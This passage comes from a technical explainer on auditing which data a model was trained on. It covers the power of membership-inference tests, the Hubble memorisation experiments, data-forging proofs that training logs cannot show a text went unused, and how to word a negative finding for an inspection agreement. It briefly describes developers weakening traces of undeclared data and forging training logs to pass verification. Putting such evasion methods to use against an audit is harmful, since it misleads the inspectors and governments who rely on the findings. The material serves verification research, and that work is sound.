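Say the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer used undeclared text, and her test has a false positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 developers like this one, 100 cheated and 900 are honest. The test clears 855 of the honest ones, whatever its power. If its power is 95%, it also clears 5 of the cheats, so 5 of the 860 cleared developers cheated, or 0.6%. In general, with π for the probability of cheating before the test, P for the power and α for the false positive rate,

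$$\Pr(\text{cheated}\mid\text{negative}) = \frac{\pi(1-P)}{\pi(1-P)+(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Power | Cheats cleared (of 100) | Chance of cheating after a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 68% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 6% | 94 | 9.9% | 12% |

Because the test has a power of 6%, the negative result barely changes the inspector's estimate of whether the developer used undeclared text. At 5% power, it would not change her estimate at all, because the test would flag honest and dishonest developers equally often.

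Tests this weak are common. On web pages, plain loss had an AUC of 0.516 for the largest Pythia model. If the scores for training pages and other pages follow bell curves of equal width, the test detects about 6% of training pages at a false positive rate of 5%. Dataset inference does better, but in the retest by Zarzecki and colleagues, it detected only 23 of 48 training sets and wrongly flagged 14 of 96 others. At those error rates, a negative result lowers the probability that a model was trained on the text from 10% to about 6%.

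A high p-value doesn't strengthen a negative result, because scores that would be unsurprising if the developer were honest may be just as unsurprising if the developer were dishonest. In that retest, the p-values for Common Crawl were close to 1, although all four models had trained on it.

Several negative results can be stronger evidence than one if the tests fail for different reasons. If two tests each have a power of 60% and their errors are independent, two negative results lower the 10% to about 1.9%. But if both tests rely on the model's loss and the text has left no trace in the loss, both will miss it, and the second result adds no evidence.

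### Measuring power with added text

Chemists face the same problem when a laboratory finds no pesticide in a water sample. To learn what that result is worth, they add a known amount of pesticide to clean water and check whether the instrument detects it. An inspector can do something similar with replicas:

1. Before examining the suspect model, she writes down the test, the kinds of text she will look for, and the rule for setting the cutoff.
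2. She trains some replicas on the declared data alone and uses them to set the cutoff.
3. She trains other replicas on the declared data plus a known amount of one kind of text, such as 3 million, 30 million or 300 million characters of English web pages.
4. She runs the test on all of these. The share of replicas it flags at each amount is an estimate of its power for that amount.

The test's *detection limit* is the smallest amount of undeclared text that it catches reliably. Suppose its power is 95% for 300 million characters (about 500 books), 60% for 30 million and 6% for 3 million. The three rows of the table then describe the same test. A negative result would lower the inspector's suspicion that the developer used 500 books from 10% to 0.6%, but a 10% suspicion that he used five books would only fall to 9.9%.

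A few replicas give only a rough estimate of the test's power. If the test flags all k replicas with added text, the tester can be 95% confident that its power is at least 0.05^(1/k), because a test with lower power would flag all k less than 5% of the time.

| Replicas with added text, all flagged | Power is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

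For the hypothetical DNA model, 29 replicas would take 16 H100 chips about nine months, and 59 would take a year and a half. She can use fewer if every score is far from the cutoff. In the earlier example of loss per byte, the suspect model was 13 standard deviations below the replicas' mean. If four replicas with added text all fall that far beyond the cutoff, a fifth is very unlikely to fall on the wrong side. This argument depends on how widely the scores spread, which she also has to estimate from a handful of models.

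The inspector can also save compute by training smaller replicas. A replica with 1 billion weights, trained on the same 300 billion letters, takes about 1.3 days instead of nine. The inspector should otherwise follow the declared recipe, including the learning rate, which Hayes and colleagues found could affect whether a test succeeds.

### The Hubble models

The most thorough published experiment of this kind used general language models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. They also trained a twin of each model on the same text plus inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256. The texts inserted 0 times are ideal non-members, because only chance separates them from the members.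 The team also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched an inserted text, so that the counts would be accurate.

The inserted texts, with all their copies, came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. For the largest model on the larger corpus, plain loss had these AUCs:

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
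| Passages from unpopular books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMLU questions | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If we again assume bell curves of equal width, a test on the book passages with a false positive rate of 5% would catch about 7% of those inserted once or four times, 22% of those inserted 16 times and 98% of those inserted 64 times. So if the loss on one passage looks normal, the inspector can be fairly sure that the developer did not train on it 64 times, but she can tell almost nothing about whether he trained on it once.

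Min-K%++ did better than plain loss at low repetition, with an AUC of 0.943 on MMLU questions inserted 16 times. But it did much worse than simpler scores on the matched OLMo data, so the inspector has to find out which test works best on her own replicas.

#### Corpus size, model size and timing

In nearly every task that Wei and colleagues tried, the 8-billion-weight model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion with the same number of copies. If the inspector shortens the training of her replicas to save compute, she will probably overestimate the power of tests for particular texts.

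Model size has the opposite effect, because larger models memorised texts after fewer copies. A replica smaller than the suspect model but trained on the same data should therefore make a test for particular texts look weaker than it is. That is the safer error when the inspector wants to support a negative finding.

Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion weights, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts were inserted in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, though checkpoints from the middle of training show that it had learned them and then lost them. Texts inserted in the last quarter left stronger traces than texts spread over the whole run. If the inspector mixes English evenly into her replicas, the power she measures applies to a developer who did the same, but it may be far too high for one who trained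 on the English text first.

#### Different questions about the same memory

Some of the inserted chat logs pair a random username with messages that reveal what kind of person is writing. When given a username and ten candidate descriptions, the models chose the right description about as often as they would by guessing. When the test was reversed, with one description and ten usernames, the best model chose correctly in 34% of cases for chats inserted 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. The first test alone would have suggested that the models had learned nothing about these users.

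Loss and extraction tests can also give different results. The 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus had a detectably lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times, but it only began to continue passages word for word when they were inserted 16 times. Wei and colleagues describe all their measurements as lower bounds on what the models had memorised.

#### From English models to a DNA model

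Hubble inserted English texts into English training data. A few million extra tokens change such a model's general ability in English very little, so each inserted text mostly affects only how the model handles that text. Wei and colleagues checked this by training three models, each with only one group of insertions, and found that the groups barely affected each other. A single model could therefore provide results for thousands of texts and every number of copies.

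English inserted into DNA would behave differently, because every page would help the model learn the language. A test for a kind of text relies on that shared effect. The inspector needs separate replicas for each amount of English, and each replica counts as one trial. Hubble is a good guide to the power of tests for particular texts, but it does not estimate the power of the loss test on a narrow model.

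### Wording a negative finding

Suppose the inspector added 300 million characters of English web pages to each of 29 replicas, and her test flagged all of them. It does not flag the developer's model. She could then report:

Our test did not flag the model. If the developer had mixed at least 300 million characters of unencoded English web pages evenly into the declared training run, the test would have had at least a 90% chance of flagging the model (95% confidence). The test wrongly flags at most 5% of models trained only on the declared data.

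This finding specifies the kind of text, the amount, how the developer would have used it, and the chance of detecting that use. The report should also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that nobody can later apply the finding to a different model.

By reporting the test's error rates with the negative result, the inspector lets each reader start from their own suspicion of the developer. "We found no evidence of English" is not enough by itself, because it would be equally true if the test had no power. Her experiments also can't establish that "the developer is almost certainly honest", since that depends on how much she suspected him beforehand, which they did not measure. If the test has 90% power and a 5% false positive rate, a government that initially saw a 10% chance of undeclared English training should lower its estimate to about 1.2%, and one that began at 50%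 should lower it to about 9.5%. The two governments may reasonably disagree about whether to accept the declaration, even though they accept the same finding.

No published study appears to have measured such error rates for a narrow model. For general and specialised language models, Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that transparent records of where the data came from are still the most reliable basis for a claim, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

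### Cases that the measurement does not cover

#### Other kinds and formats

The finding above covers English web pages. It is little evidence about Python code, Korean novels or chess games, and no evidence about an encoding that the inspector never tried. She can test more kinds of text, but each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate each, an honest developer has a 64% chance of failing at least one. To keep his overall risk near 5%, she must run each test at about 0.25%. If scores with and without undeclared text follow bell curves of equal width, a test with 95% power at the 5% cutoff has about 69% power at the stricter one.

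The format of a test can matter as much as its content. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a missing word, into training data either as completed sentences or as multiple-choice questions. When a model had trained on the multiple-choice version of a question but was tested by filling in the blank, its accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. An inspector who knew only the fill-in format could have taken the falling scores as a sign that the model had never seen the questions.

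#### Paraphrased and generated text

Wei and colleagues also used the chatbot model GPT-4.1 mini to write several versions of each biography and each MMLU question, then trained models on these versions. The models failed to answer the MMLU questions in their original wording, but they could still supply personal details from the biographies. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-weight model did this more accurately than a model trained on many exact copies.

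A test based on a text's exact wording can miss a paraphrase that a test based on its facts may detect. Paraphrases and text generated by another model are less of a problem for the loss test for English, because both are still English. But the test's power could differ if generated text is more uniform than the web pages in the inspector's replicas. She can check this by adding generated text to some of the replicas.

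#### Text that later training overwrote

The Hubble models lost the early texts even though they kept training on English. The inspector can train replicas on English first and then on DNA for a long stage, to see whether her test still detects the English. If the test flags these replicas about as rarely as ones trained without any English, she must state that her negative finding does not rule out earlier training on text. She could then check for that only with early checkpoints or a training record.

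A developer may also deliberately weaken the traces that undeclared text leaves. If so, the test's power, as measured on ordinary replicas, would not apply to that developer's model.

### The same weights from different data

A theoretical result limits what any test of the finished weights could prove. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) examined a common way for a company to show that it had removed a person's data from a model, which was to show that the weights are close to what training without the data would have produced. They argue that this proves nothing, because training with the data could have produced the same weights.

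A training step depends on a batch of examples only through their average gradient, and two batches with no examples in common can have almost the same average. Suppose the developer logs the checkpoints and the batch used at each step, and a verifier accepts a step if repeating it reproduces the recorded checkpoint within a small tolerance. A second dataset *forges* the original training dataset if, for every step in the log, it contains a batch that would also pass.

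Thudi and colleagues prove that this is likely under certain conditions. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient of one example, summed over all the weights, and let b be the number of examples in a batch. The average over a batch has a variance of σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average is more than ε away from its mean is at most q = σ²/(bε²). If a batch from each dataset falls within ε of the same mean, they are within 2ε of each other. For a log of m steps and a second dataset with n batches,

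$$\Pr(\text{every step can be forged to within } 2\varepsilon) \ge \big[(1-q)(1-q^n)\big]^m,$$

where σ² is the largest variance at any step. With σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and batches of a million examples, q is 0.0001, and a log of 1,000 steps can be forged with a probability of at least 90%. With batches of 10,000, q is 0.01 and the formula guarantees almost nothing. As the batches grow, the probability approaches 1.

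Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor the log can show that a text went unused. A developer can make an auditable claim only about the process, such as having run a particular algorithm in a way that outsiders could check.

#### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires a tolerance above zero and a developer who can make batches as large as he likes. It also assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution, so that their batches have the same mean gradient. This last assumption fails for a forger who wants to replace English with DNA, because the two kinds of data move the weights in different directions. Averaging over larger batches makes that difference clearer.

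The theorem matters more when the declared data contains English. A developer who declares one collection of biomedical abstracts but secretly uses another might well be able to explain every training step with the declared abstracts. An inspector who needs to rule out such a substitution cannot rely on the weights.

#### Refuting a membership claim

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies the idea to a company accused of training on a particular example. The company replies with a training log that leads to nearly the same weights without the example. Kong and colleagues call this a proof of repudiation. It is meant to raise reasonable doubt that the company used the example, but it doesn't show that the company never did.

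They tried this on image classifiers with 62,000 to 5.75 million weights. They report valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They counted a proof as valid if the two models were close and membership tests, including LiRA, gave the same results on both.

The approach fails for examples unlike the rest of the data, because no combination of other examples changes the weights in the same way. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model with one example per batch. They suggest that membership tests are better suited to telling familiar kinds of data from unfamiliar ones.

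English text is very unfamiliar data for a DNA model. If the model's vocabulary consists of bytes, training on any position in a DNA sequence lowers the raw score of the letter "e", and only text containing an "e" raises it. A training log that lists only DNA therefore probably could not account for the steps in which the model learned to predict that letter. This argument is weaker if the developer encoded the English as DNA letters, because the encoded text uses the same four tokens as DNA.

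Even if the log passed at every step, a positive result on the loss test would remain unexplained, because the developer's model would still predict English and replicas trained on the declared data would not. Choi and colleagues' protocol, which fixes the order of the data in advance, would also stop the developer from choosing a convenient batch for each step.

#### Exact and approximate forgery

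In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) dispute how far forgery is possible. They give conditions that a verifier can check on a real checkpoint and prove that, if they hold, no other set of examples produces exactly that training step. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including some that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. In the announcement of a talk on the work, Baluta presents the check as a way for courts to resolve disputes over training data beyond reasonable doubt.

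Thudi and colleagues define forgery to allow a small error at each step, while Baluta and colleagues allow none. Baluta and colleagues also find that small errors grow during training and lead to clearly different final models.

Demanding zero error is difficult because even an honest rerun may not match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. This order may differ between chips, and even between runs on the same chip.

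Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, therefore measured the size of these honest errors in several types of network, including transformers, the type behind most language models. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets her tolerance at the level of hardware noise would detect those forgeries. Where the original hardware and software are available, as they might be under the 2025 draft agreement, she could even require zero error.

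Suliman and colleagues also examined whether better forgeries might exist. Infinitely many batches can produce the same gradient if their values can be any real numbers. Finding one made of valid examples, such as images whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, is much harder. They conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but have no proof. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) puts bounds on how much of the space of possible data could forge a given step. Its analysis of the usual batch training assumes a smooth loss function.

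These replies help an inspector who can repeat training steps from a log, but not one who has only the finished weights. If an inspector with only the weights finds no English, she still can't rule out that the developer used some text and that later training removed every trace of it.

### Absence of text and absence of ability

An agreement might depend on whether the developer's declaration is true, or on whether the model has the abilities that undeclared text would give it. A model can train on text without gaining a general ability from it. In the Hubble experiments, models that had trained on some of a benchmark's questions generally did no better on its other questions, and on WinoGrande they did worse. A model can also learn to write English without training on any of the articles an inspector tests, because it can learn from other English text.

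Negative results from membership inference, dataset inference and extraction are evidence only about the particular texts tested, not evidence that the model lacks an ability. For example, Pythia can write fluent English, even though extraction recovers almost nothing of the novels it was trained on.

A negative result from the loss test is mainly evidence about what the model can do now. If the suspect model predicts English no better than the replicas do, it cannot currently write English in any encoding the inspector tried, whatever data the developer once used. How strongly the result counts against undeclared text in the training data depends on the test's power to detect it, as measured by the inspector. A little more training might also restore a dormant ability, and anyone with the weights can train the model on English after the inspection.

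The replicas with added text can help negotiators decide what detection limit they need. The inspector can test what each replica can do, as well as whether her test flags it. If even the replicas with 300 million added characters cannot write a coherent paragraph or a working program, a detection limit of 300 million may be low enough for an agreement concerned with those abilities, although a developer who trained on less undeclared text would still have made a false declaration.
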